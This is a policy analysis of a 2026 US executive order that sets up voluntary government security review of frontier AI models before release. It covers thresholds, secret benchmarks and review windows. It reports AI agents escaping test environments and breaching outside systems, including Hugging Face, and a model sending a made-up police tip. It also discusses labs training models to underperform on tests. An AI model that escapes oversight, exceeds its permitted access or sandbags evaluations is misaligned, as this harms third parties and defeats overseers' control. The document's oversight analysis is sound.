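# Secure deployment of advanced AI models as a US federal goal: what a security review before release could require of the labs

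## What the federal order of June 2026 asks for

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instructs US federal agencies on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. The Federal Register published it three days later (*Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Its third section, "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review in which companies would show the government their most cyber-capable AI models before releasing them. The agencies finished the design, known as the framework, around the start of August 2026, but the administration has not published it. The available sources on what the review asks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the other companies that train such models (the labs) are therefore the order, official guidance, press reports and court filings.

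### From training to general release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A lab trains one by running text, code and other data through a program with a vast number of adjustable numbers, and gradually changing those numbers until the output is good. The final numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in files, so anyone who copies the files has the model.

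Labs use safeguards to limit what users can get from a model. They train some into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse requests for malware. They run others outside the model on their own servers, such as filters that screen requests and checks on who holds an account. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters and account checks, and can often remove the refusals with further training.

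A new model usually reaches the public in stages, though labs differ in how strictly they keep to them:

- Training. Only the lab handles the model, but the model may already be running code and using tools in test environments.
- Internal deployment. The lab's own staff put the model to work, for example on programming and research, before or without any outside release.
- Trusted partners. A limited set of outside organisations get the model early, usually so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.
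- General release. Customers and the public get the model, normally behind safeguards. If the lab publishes the weights themselves (an "open" model), it cannot recall them.

### Why the order came

In April 2026 Anthropic announced it was limiting the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. According to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the announcement alarmed both Silicon Valley and Washington. A bank can use such a model to find and patch flaws in its own systems, but a criminal can use it to find the same flaws first. Much of the order is meant to give defenders a head start by getting them the model some weeks before everyone else.

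Trump nearly signed a version of the order in May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that officials had already invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony. The White House called it off after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks campaigned against the draft overnight. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

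Accounts of that draft conflict. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*, which dates the cancellation to 21 May, describes a mandatory 90-day review. Lennett's account is better supported. He quotes the draft as saying developers "would be able to" give the government access for up to 90 days, and reports that it already contained the signed order's ban on licensing. On that evidence, the review was voluntary in both versions, and the main change between May and June was the cut from 90 days to 30.

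### Section 3, clause by clause

The full text of the order is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 is about a page long, and most of its meaning depends on a few phrases.

Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop and maintain a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests, to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also settle the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a determination the Director of the National Security Agency makes after consulting other officials. Read strictly, the clause has the director set the threshold, but it is less clear who decides whether a particular model meets it, since the next clause mentions only "the Federal Government". The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The White House's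 summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the benchmark slightly differently, as something against which industry may assess its models. The order leaves open whether labs can run the tests themselves, which would put them in a much better position than waiting for a result.

Clause (b) is the framework. It lists three things that a lab would be able to do:

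- Ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation.
- Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the lab plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
- Work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Each of these is optional for the lab. The 30 days end when the model is released to partners, which is earlier than the public launch date that many press accounts use. The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner. The order doesn't define "access", which could mean an account on the lab's servers, a version of the model with the safeguards switched off, or a copy of the weights. These would give a tester very different powers. Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements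 on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, which are presumably meant to protect the lab's model while officials are handling it.

Under clause (c), nobody may read the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Licensing would mean that a lab could not release a model until a public authority had approved it, and some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Clause (c) closes that road, but only as far as section 3 is concerned. Section 5 of the order preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used one of those, an export-control power, in a directive to Anthropic that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, as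 Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) recounts. (Protect Democracy is a non-profit organisation that is suing for the framework's text, so its account is a litigant's.)

### What the section leaves out

The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition.

The order also sets no standard for judging whether a covered model is too dangerous to release. The threshold determines only which models are covered, and section 3 has no provision for what happens if the government's testers object to what they find. On the text alone, a lab could hand over a model, wait out the period, hear serious objections and release it anyway.

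Section 3 also sets no security standard for the labs. Section 1 makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries". The weights of frontier models are presumably a prime target, but the order does not specify how labs should guard them. The closest provision is in a companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued on 5 June. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technology. That could include shared information, joint testing and technical support. As far as the published description shows, the memorandum offers help but sets no minimum security requirement.

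The section does not mention internal deployment. A lab may ask about a model "under development", but the only event the section ties to a date is release to partners.

In July, before the framework existed, the Congressional Research Service identified three ways the voluntary design could fail: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that officials may ask participating labs probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and the results of the lab's own attack tests, and that federal systems become more attractive targets as they hold more of this material. The order provides no new money, so agencies must pay for the work out of existing budgets.

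### The agencies, and a change of vocabulary

Five bodies matter most for what follows.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) belongs to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. It gathers foreign intelligence from communications and helps to protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its director sets the threshold.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and works with operators of critical infrastructure such as utilities and hospitals.
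- The Treasury stands first among the departments that section 3 charges with the work. It also leads a clearinghouse, since named GOLD EAGLE, that coordinates the discovery and repair of software flaws.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and houses the government's centre for testing frontier models.
- The National Cyber Director heads a White House office that coordinates cyber policy. Sean Cairncross held the post while the agencies carried out the order; Kirsten Davies, chief information officer at the Defense Department, was named to succeed him in November, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

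The order divides the work a little oddly. NIST's centre had the most relevant civilian experience, because under earlier agreements Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. But the order gives the leading role in measurement to an intelligence agency that publishes little. It names NIST only as a body to consult and does not mention the centre.

On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about reports that someone had directed the centre to stop publishing its evaluations (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent leader, was publishing no research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the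 AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will influence the centre's findings. Others think closeness to the President might bring it more standing and more money.

The documents also use two sets of names, because on 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law permits, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. Federal documents since October 2026 use "SI" to mean AI, although "superintelligence" in academic writing usually means a system far beyond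 human ability.

### What is known of the framework

An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported the same day that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Asked about publication, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Several large technology companies went to Washington the next day to go through the document. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to share it beyond the companies that might take part. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret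 White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those companies.

Some of the framework's contents reached the press second-hand. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) draws on reports and on a person familiar with a briefing. By its account, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the lab keeps private) that show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, and a mixed group of administration officials would run the review, with no single agency in charge. These details are plausible and fit the order, but they come from very few people. They may also have changed since. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*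 (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was already considering widening the coverage.

The administration defended the secrecy by citing national security and the fact that the document was still evolving. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". The distinction seems right, because someone who knows the test questions can train a model to do badly on them and stay under the threshold, while knowing how long officials keep a model or whom a lab should contact would not help anyone do that.

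Protect Democracy requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished. The two sides then agreed on which records the government would look for, and on 30 October the government said it would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. The details come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarises the government's letter and its index of the 30 records, which total 60 pages.

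The index of withheld papers lists the framework as a seven-page Word document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Seven pages leave little room for detailed testing protocols or security requirements, so if those exist they are probably in other documents. Another 28 records are messages to labs naming trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release. The earliest is from 25 June, five weeks before the framework's date, so the government was already approving partners while it was still writing the framework.

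The grounds for refusal are also hard to reconcile with what officials said in August. The government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1 of the Act, which protects properly classified information. Someone may have classified the text later, or the final version may contain classified passages that the official did not take into account. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claim, and public reporting up to early December 2026 contains no released or leaked text.

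By then officials had turned their attention to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord is about how companies police themselves and is separate from the review under the June order. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and companies met on 3 December and set dates for internal controls and outside auditors.

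### Three questions inside the word "secure"

"Secure deployment" covers at least three separate questions, and a lab could do well on one and badly on the others.

Section 3 focuses on whether people can use the model to do harm through hacking. Answering this requires testing the most the model can do, testing whether its safeguards hold, and deciding who gets access and when.

To judge whether someone could steal a model, an assessor would have to examine the lab's servers, staff, suppliers and rented data centres, because testing the model can't answer that question. Theft also matters for misuse, because a thief with the weights can avoid the filters and account checks the lab was relying on.

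The June order does not address whether a model can act outside the bounds its operators set. The issue became pressing in July, when OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that, because the framework is secret, outside researchers cannot tell whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure.

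On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling such cases, and The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their central definition. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or human oversight imposed by the operator. The definition excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking, because the agencies treat those as instructed. The agencies also advise labs to restrict the channels through which an agent could copy model weights, which overlaps with protecting the weights from theft.

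The guidance is for organisations that train and evaluate agents, so it applies at the start of the sequence of stages, while the review in section 3 comes near the end. By the time a nearly finished model reaches the government's testers, it may have spent months running code inside the lab.

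## Which models would be reviewed

The term "covered frontier model" determines which models reach the government's testers. Under the White House order, a model is covered if it meets the cyber threshold that the Director of the NSA sets. The order contains no number, list of skills or example, so nobody can tell from it alone whether a given model is covered.

The same label appears in section 2 of the order, which has CISA help public bodies and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. So the label marks a model as both something to review and something worth having. These two purposes could call for different thresholds, because a hospital would benefit from any model that finds flaws cheaply, while a small team of reviewers would want to spend its time on the few most dangerous models.

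Once a model is on sale, the NSA can test it like any other customer and designate it without the lab's cooperation or consent. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the agency decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", and he is right about models already on sale. Before release, the NSA can test a model only if the lab provides access, so an early designation depends in practice on the lab coming forward.

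The framework reportedly uses different criteria, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also described on 4 August. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which the order's cyber test leaves out. The "state of the art" also shifts as models improve, whereas a capability threshold stays the same until someone changes it. If the NSA had set its threshold at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that caused the alarm in April, every later model that hacks as well would be covered. The list would keep growing and eventually include small, cheap models. A state-of-the-art test would keep the list short, but a model as dangerous as Mythos Preview would drop off it once better ones existed.

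It isn't clear which definition officials apply, or whether a model must meet both. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models among the questions the secrecy had left unsettled.

### Compute, cost and revenue

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, so someone has to test the model to find out whether it meets the threshold. Most other AI rules use quantities that a lab can look up in its own records.

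The most common test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a typical language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and Trump revoked in January 2025, used that number as its threshold, and the state laws of California and New York use it too. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, and the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June add a financial criterion.

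| Rule | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, for the main duties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year |
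| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Cyber capability at a classified threshold | None |

Compute is the easiest of these to apply early, because a lab knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and the figure doesn't depend on whether the lab ever releases the model. But compute is only a proxy for ability. Labs keep getting the same ability from less training, and they can pass on much of a large model's skill by training a small model on its outputs (distillation), which takes a fraction of the operations. A compute threshold would miss a small model that is very good at hacking and include a huge one that is bad at it. The 2023 order set the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower, apparently because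 one number would not suit every danger.

A Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress based its threshold on the data centre rather than the model, and set it at a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a site would need about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold would identify sites capable of frontier training but not the models trained there.

The $100 million test in the AI Kill Switch Act is a compute threshold expressed in dollars, so the amount of compute needed to meet it rises as prices fall. If a rented chip costs $2.50 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the price halves, the same sum buys 1.2 × 10²⁶, and some models that would have met the test at the old price no longer do. This might suit a legislator who wants to spare smaller companies, but it makes little sense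 if the danger comes from a fixed level of ability. The bill partly deals with this by having the Department of Homeland Security update the definitions every year.

Its revenue test would be a poor trigger for a review before release. The company must have earned the $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular system, a new model falls outside the test until at least the January after its launch, because it has no earlier revenue, and by then the lab may have replaced it. If it means a whole product line, an established lab's new models are covered at once, but a new company's first model is not. The delay does less harm to the bill's own purpose, which is to keep the ability to shut systems down.

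Anthropic's version avoids part of this problem, because a well-funded company with no product would still qualify through its research spending. But a developer must meet both halves of the test, so a small one that trained a dangerous model cheaply would be exempt. Anthropic concedes in the framework that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and that a capability threshold may make sense later. The company has a stake in the proposal, which would bind it and its main rivals alike while sparing smaller entrants. By November it had turned the proposal into a draft bill and was circulating it privately in Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

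*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a more principled case for looking at companies. It argues that frontier rules should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Such rules would apply to every model a lab makes, including ones it never sells. The White House accord of September takes a similar but cruder approach. It applies to the six companies that signed it, which CNA lists as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and any such list leaves out companies that weren't invited to sign.

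Which models are reviewed also depends on how "large" is measured. A draft statute by Dean Ball includes a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year. This measures a company's public reach, but a security review would take place before release, when the lab may have shown the model only to a few dozen trusted partners.

If the worry is hacking, none of these measures can replace a test of a model's hacking ability. They would work better as a screen, where compute or spending could determine which models have to be tested and the results could determine which are covered. The order has no such screen, at least in its public text, so it relies on labs to volunteer.

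### The "step-change" reading

On the day of the signing, former White House adviser David Sacks described a narrower scope, writing that the framework should apply "only to models that represent a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", as Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* reports. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* reports his examples of Mythos, which would count, and the move from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which would not. He said this was the agreed intention in discussions he had joined. The White House science office said around the same time that the government was not "conducting oversight of all new models".

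The order does not use the phrase "step-change". A step-change test would compare a model with its predecessor, whereas the order's threshold compares it with a fixed level. A model already above the threshold stays above it after a small update. A lab could also improve its models steadily without any single update looking like a step-change. For example, ten updates that each raise some measure of hacking ability by 5% raise it by 63% in total.

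The harder problem is who decides whether a model is a step-change in cyber capability. Nobody can know until someone has measured that capability, which is what the review is supposed to do. A lab that regards its model as a routine update has no reason to ask the government for a determination, so in practice the lab would decide, based on its internal tests and perhaps its choice of version number. Labs do test their models for hacking ability, and the big ones would probably notice another Mythos, but they also have a commercial reason to classify doubtful cases as "incremental".

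The government has not clearly followed Sacks's reading of the rule. In late June, *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be limited to a small set of US companies at the government's request. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes a two-week gated rollout of the same model. Going by its version number, GPT-5.6 looks like the kind of update that Sacks said would be exempt. Officials may have judged it a real jump in ability or may not have shared his reading. In August, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The agency's wish does not change the rule, but its director sets the threshold.

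One fix would be to compare each new model with the last one the government examined, rather than the last one the lab released. Small changes would then add up until they triggered a review. Someone would still have to run a quick test on every new version.

### The case for a secret benchmark

The argument for classifying the benchmark starts from the risk that a lab could train on public questions, here in order to score low and avoid review. Copies of the questions can also slip into the training data by accident. The premise holds for the test questions themselves. It is weaker for a general description of the skills under test, since a lab can't easily make a model worse at finding software flaws without making it worse at programming, which customers pay for. (It could train the model to refuse or underperform on such tasks, so testers would have to look for that.)

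Another premise is that adversaries could learn what matters from the test. A question built around an undisclosed flaw in a water utility's control system would reveal the flaw. A full set of questions might also show which attacks the NSA fears most and which it has overlooked. The premise seems correct for such detailed material, but it is much weaker for broad categories, because any competent foreign intelligence service already knows that finding unknown flaws in widely used software is valuable.

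Semafor's *View* says the review's real use, which officials have been less open about, is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming. It says this knowledge could be strategically valuable for attack as well as defence, and that a government would want to keep it private anyway. If so, the government has a reason to keep the results secret, and perhaps the questions, but that doesn't explain why a lab should be unable to learn where the threshold lies.

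The argument for secrecy justifies keeping the questions and some of the results secret, but not classifying the threshold.

### What secrecy costs

Labs plan releases months ahead, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that companies were asking to know early whether models under development would be covered. Sacks argued that a 30-day review need not delay releases, because labs can run it alongside their other preparations. That works only if a lab knows in time that it will need a review. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, officials at the August briefing did not let attendees scan or photograph the framework, so companies that had commented on a draft were relying largely on memory for the final text. Companies outside the room had less information, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted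 that they could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained in TechCentral.ie that the United States still has no predictable process set out in law, and that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of firms.

Outsiders cannot check the benchmark, so few people could tell if it is badly built. Nor can outsiders tell whether officials apply it equally. In Federal News Network's report, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the order for rejecting licensing but warned that it should not become a way to punish companies for political or arbitrary reasons. A published threshold would make such abuse easier to spot. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither side has to disclose that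 a review took place.

A secret benchmark can also go out of date without anyone outside knowing. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director said that US companies had recently disclosed AI discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Breaking a cipher is a different skill from exploiting a bug, and a benchmark finished in the summer may not measure the ability to break ciphers.

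De Mooy proposes a middle course modeled on export controls. For decades, the government has published the thresholds for those controls, such as key lengths for encryption or performance figures for hardware, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests doing the same for AI, with a public screen based on computing or capability that is updated as models change, and detailed attack tests that are kept secret.

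The comparison is imperfect, because an engineer can read a key length off a specification, but no specification lists a model's hacking ability. A public criterion would have to describe a task, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a fully updated web browser without human help and within a stated budget. The government could publish practice questions so that labs could estimate where their models stand, and keep the actual test questions secret. Some labs might aim to stay just below the threshold, which is a drawback, but a lab that knows the threshold can also plan to exceed it and book a review. Judging by the arguments made publicly so far, this arrangement would keep most of the benefits of secrecy and remove much of the uncertainty.

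### Hard cases

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. A capability threshold should treat them as one model, since the filters around the model don't change what it can do. If officials looked instead at what a customer can obtain, only the less restricted version might qualify. In June, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, the administration revoked public access to an earlier Fable over security fears despite the safeguards on the public version, which points towards the stricter view. Even if both versions count as one model, a lab could pass review with a heavily guarded version and later offer the same model with fewer restrictions. Under Anthropic's own framework, a developer would have to publish a new safety report when it deploys a model under materially weaker safeguards than those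 on an earlier model of comparable or greater capability. A security review could use the same trigger.

It is unclear whether the review would cover OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs less than the flagship GPT-6 Astra but is nearly as capable. According to Semafor, people familiar with the plans told Politico that the vetting would cover only top-tier products and exempt lower-cost ones. Under the order's text, however, Sol is covered if it meets the threshold, whatever its price. Exempting cheaper models could also mean exempting the more dangerous ones. Suppose a flagship breaks into a system on 10% of attempts, and a model at a fifth of the price succeeds on 5%. An attacker with a fixed budget would get two and a half times as many break-ins from the cheaper model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive",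 CBS News reported. He is not required to say whether it also submitted Sol.

A model can also change after the review. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of material, uses very little computing compared with the original run, but fine-tuning for security work might lift a model over the threshold. California's law adds the computing used for later fine-tuning to a model's total, which keeps a covered model covered but doesn't establish when it needs another review. European Commission guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the change uses more than a third of the original compute. For a model of 10²⁶ operations that would be over 3 × 10²⁵, probably far more than anyone needs to improve its hacking. A capability test is better than a compute threshold for detecting such changes, provided that someone repeats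 it. The order doesn't address fine-tuning. A sensible rule would require a new test after any substantial training on code or security tasks, however little computing it used.

The order barely reaches the last case, a model that a lab keeps for its own use, because the only date it sets depends on release to partners. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. It covers only operators that offer a system to third parties, and its definition of a "covered incident" excludes anything that happens during structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes, the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not cover that breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. A simple compute threshold would cover an internal model as soon as its training passed the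 threshold. Anthropic's framework would cover it through the developer, whose regular risk reports would have to include any internal model substantially riskier than the ones it sells.

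## When a review would take place, and what can go wrong before release

Under the June order, the government is the only outside party with access to a model until the lab gives it to trusted partners. CBS News and the law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), instead described companies sharing previews with the government before models reach the public. One Federal News Network article gave both versions.

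Officials would have less time under the public-release version than under the text. Suppose partners have a model for two weeks before launch, the length De Mooy gave for the gated rollout of GPT-5.6. If the 30 days ended at launch, officials would have the model for only 16 days before the partners' staff started using it. A serious finding in the last 14 days would come too late to keep the model from them.

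The clause also gives labs a lot of discretion. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a lab that handed over its model three days before the partners got it would still fit the order's description. The order sets no length for the partner stage, which could last two weeks or half a year. And the 30 days are counted back from the date developers "plan to release" a model, so it's unclear whether officials get more time if the release is delayed.

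### The proposed windows compared

The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and members of Congress have since proposed other lengths. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which he unveiled in July, would make providers give the NSA access to a model at least 21 calendar days before it enters commerce. Warner's testers could end up with more time than the order allows, because his 21 days is a minimum and the order's 30 days is a maximum. A bill to create an AI Safety Board would set the period at 45 days. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, has a 30-day evaluation with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology.

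The table compares them using an imaginary lab that has a version ready for outside testers on Monday 1 February 2027 and hands it over that day. The lab wants partners to have the model for two weeks before general release. The table gives the earliest launch date if the testers use their whole period. Where that period ends at general release, the partners' two weeks fit inside it.

| Proposal | Length of the window | Event that ends it | Earliest general release |
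|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill | At least 21 days | Entry into commerce | 22 February |
| June order, as many reports had it | Up to 30 days | General release | 3 March |
| American AI Security Act | 30 days | First release | 3 March |
| June order, as written | Up to 30 days | Release to partners | 17 March |
| AI Safety Board bill | 45 days | General release (assumed) | 18 March |
| American AI Security Act, extended | 60 days | First release | 2 April |
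| May draft | Up to 90 days | Release to partners (assumed) | 16 May |

If early access for partners counts as commerce, or as a first release, the dates for Warner's bill and the American AI Security Act move back by two weeks. The point at which a window ends can matter as much as its length. For example, the order as written and the 45-day bill produce launch dates one day apart.

The proposals also differ in what happens if the government does not finish its review in time. Under the American AI Security Act, the lab could then deploy its model, MeriTalk reports. King & Spalding point out that Warner's bill does not make release depend on finished testing or specify what happens if testing is incomplete after 21 days. The order has no provision for this either. In all three cases, then, the government would bear most of the consequences of a slow review.

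### What a month costs, and what fits into it

A month is a long time at the current pace of releases. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one capability index, found in 2026 that the median model at the top of the index stayed there for about seven weeks. Thirty days is about 60% of that time, and the draft's 90 days would have been nearly twice as long. Sacks, who wrote that "in the AI race, every day counts," called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" for the labs. He said that lawyers who draft such orders had told him these were calendar days, not business days.

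How much a lab loses by waiting depends on whether its rivals wait too. If every lab waits 30 days, customers get each new generation a month later, but each leader keeps its seven-week lead. A lab loses ground when it waits and a rival doesn't. That is fairly likely under a voluntary scheme, especially one that leaves out open models, as the framework reportedly did in August. No American scheme binds labs in China, but at least among American labs, competition is a stronger argument against a voluntary window than against one that applies to everyone.

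If a lab needs a month for other preparations, running the review at the same time, as Sacks suggested, could add almost no delay. But a lab that is still preparing a model is usually still changing it, so officials would be testing a different version from the one customers get. If they wait for the final version, less of the lab's preparation remains to run alongside the review, so the review adds more delay. Officials reportedly asked for models that were nearly ready to launch, which suggests they put accurate test results ahead of a faster release.

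Delay can also harm security. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official now at the security company Finite State, told Federal News Network that the secrecy and the early-access pilots would keep defenders waiting for models they could already be using. A hospital that isn't a partner goes without the tool during the window. This matters most if attackers already have something comparable, perhaps from a foreign lab. If they don't, the hospital loses less by waiting, and the partners can repair widely used software in the meantime.

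The security case against a 30-day review is that it leaves little time for testing. In the example, federal staff would have 21 working days between 1 February and 2 March, excluding weekends and Presidents' Day, to set up access, run their tests and interpret the results. If they find a weakness that the lab can fix, the lab needs time to fix it and the testers need time to test again. Allowing a working week for each leaves 11 working days for the first round. The Congressional Research Service shared this concern, and the extension in Gottheimer's bill suggests that he and Lawler expect some reviews to overrun.

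Thirty days is probably enough for a prepared team to measure how well a model hacks, but it looks barely long enough to measure, fix problems and measure again. Nobody outside government can check either estimate, because there is no public record of a real model's full thirty-day review. A fixed period also doesn't suit every model. A small update might need a few days, while a model with abilities that the testers have never seen might need three months.

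### What went wrong before release in 2026

A longer window would help only with dangers that begin at release. But in 2026, labs disclosed a series of cases in which models did harm during training or testing.

The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face, which took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (models that can use tools and take actions on their own) had joined the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, ten days before the date on the government's review framework.

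On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. CBS News reported a fourth such incident in September. Anthropic also said that one of its models had sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July.

That last case appears in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. In about half of them, the actions reached an outside party. He lists the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance payments, forms on a US State Department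 site, and a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed a malicious software package. Google's case was a breach in May involving its Gemini model. He also gives his own tally of over 80 incidents, but his firm works in this field and nobody seems to have checked that number, so the 30 disclosed accounts are the more reliable figure.

According to the column, all of these cases occurred during training or evaluation. A review timed to release would have come too late to catch them. The Hugging Face case is the clearest example because OpenAI had not released the model involved. Even if the framework had been in force and OpenAI had followed it perfectly, the 30 days would have started only when a release to partners was near.

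A release review could still have had some indirect value. Officials who had examined an earlier model from the same lab might have noticed that it tended to go beyond its assigned task, and warned the lab before it tested the next one. A review might also keep a badly behaved model from reaching millions of users, where it could do more damage than in a lab. But it would have helped Hugging Face only if officials had spotted the tendency earlier and OpenAI had acted on the warning.

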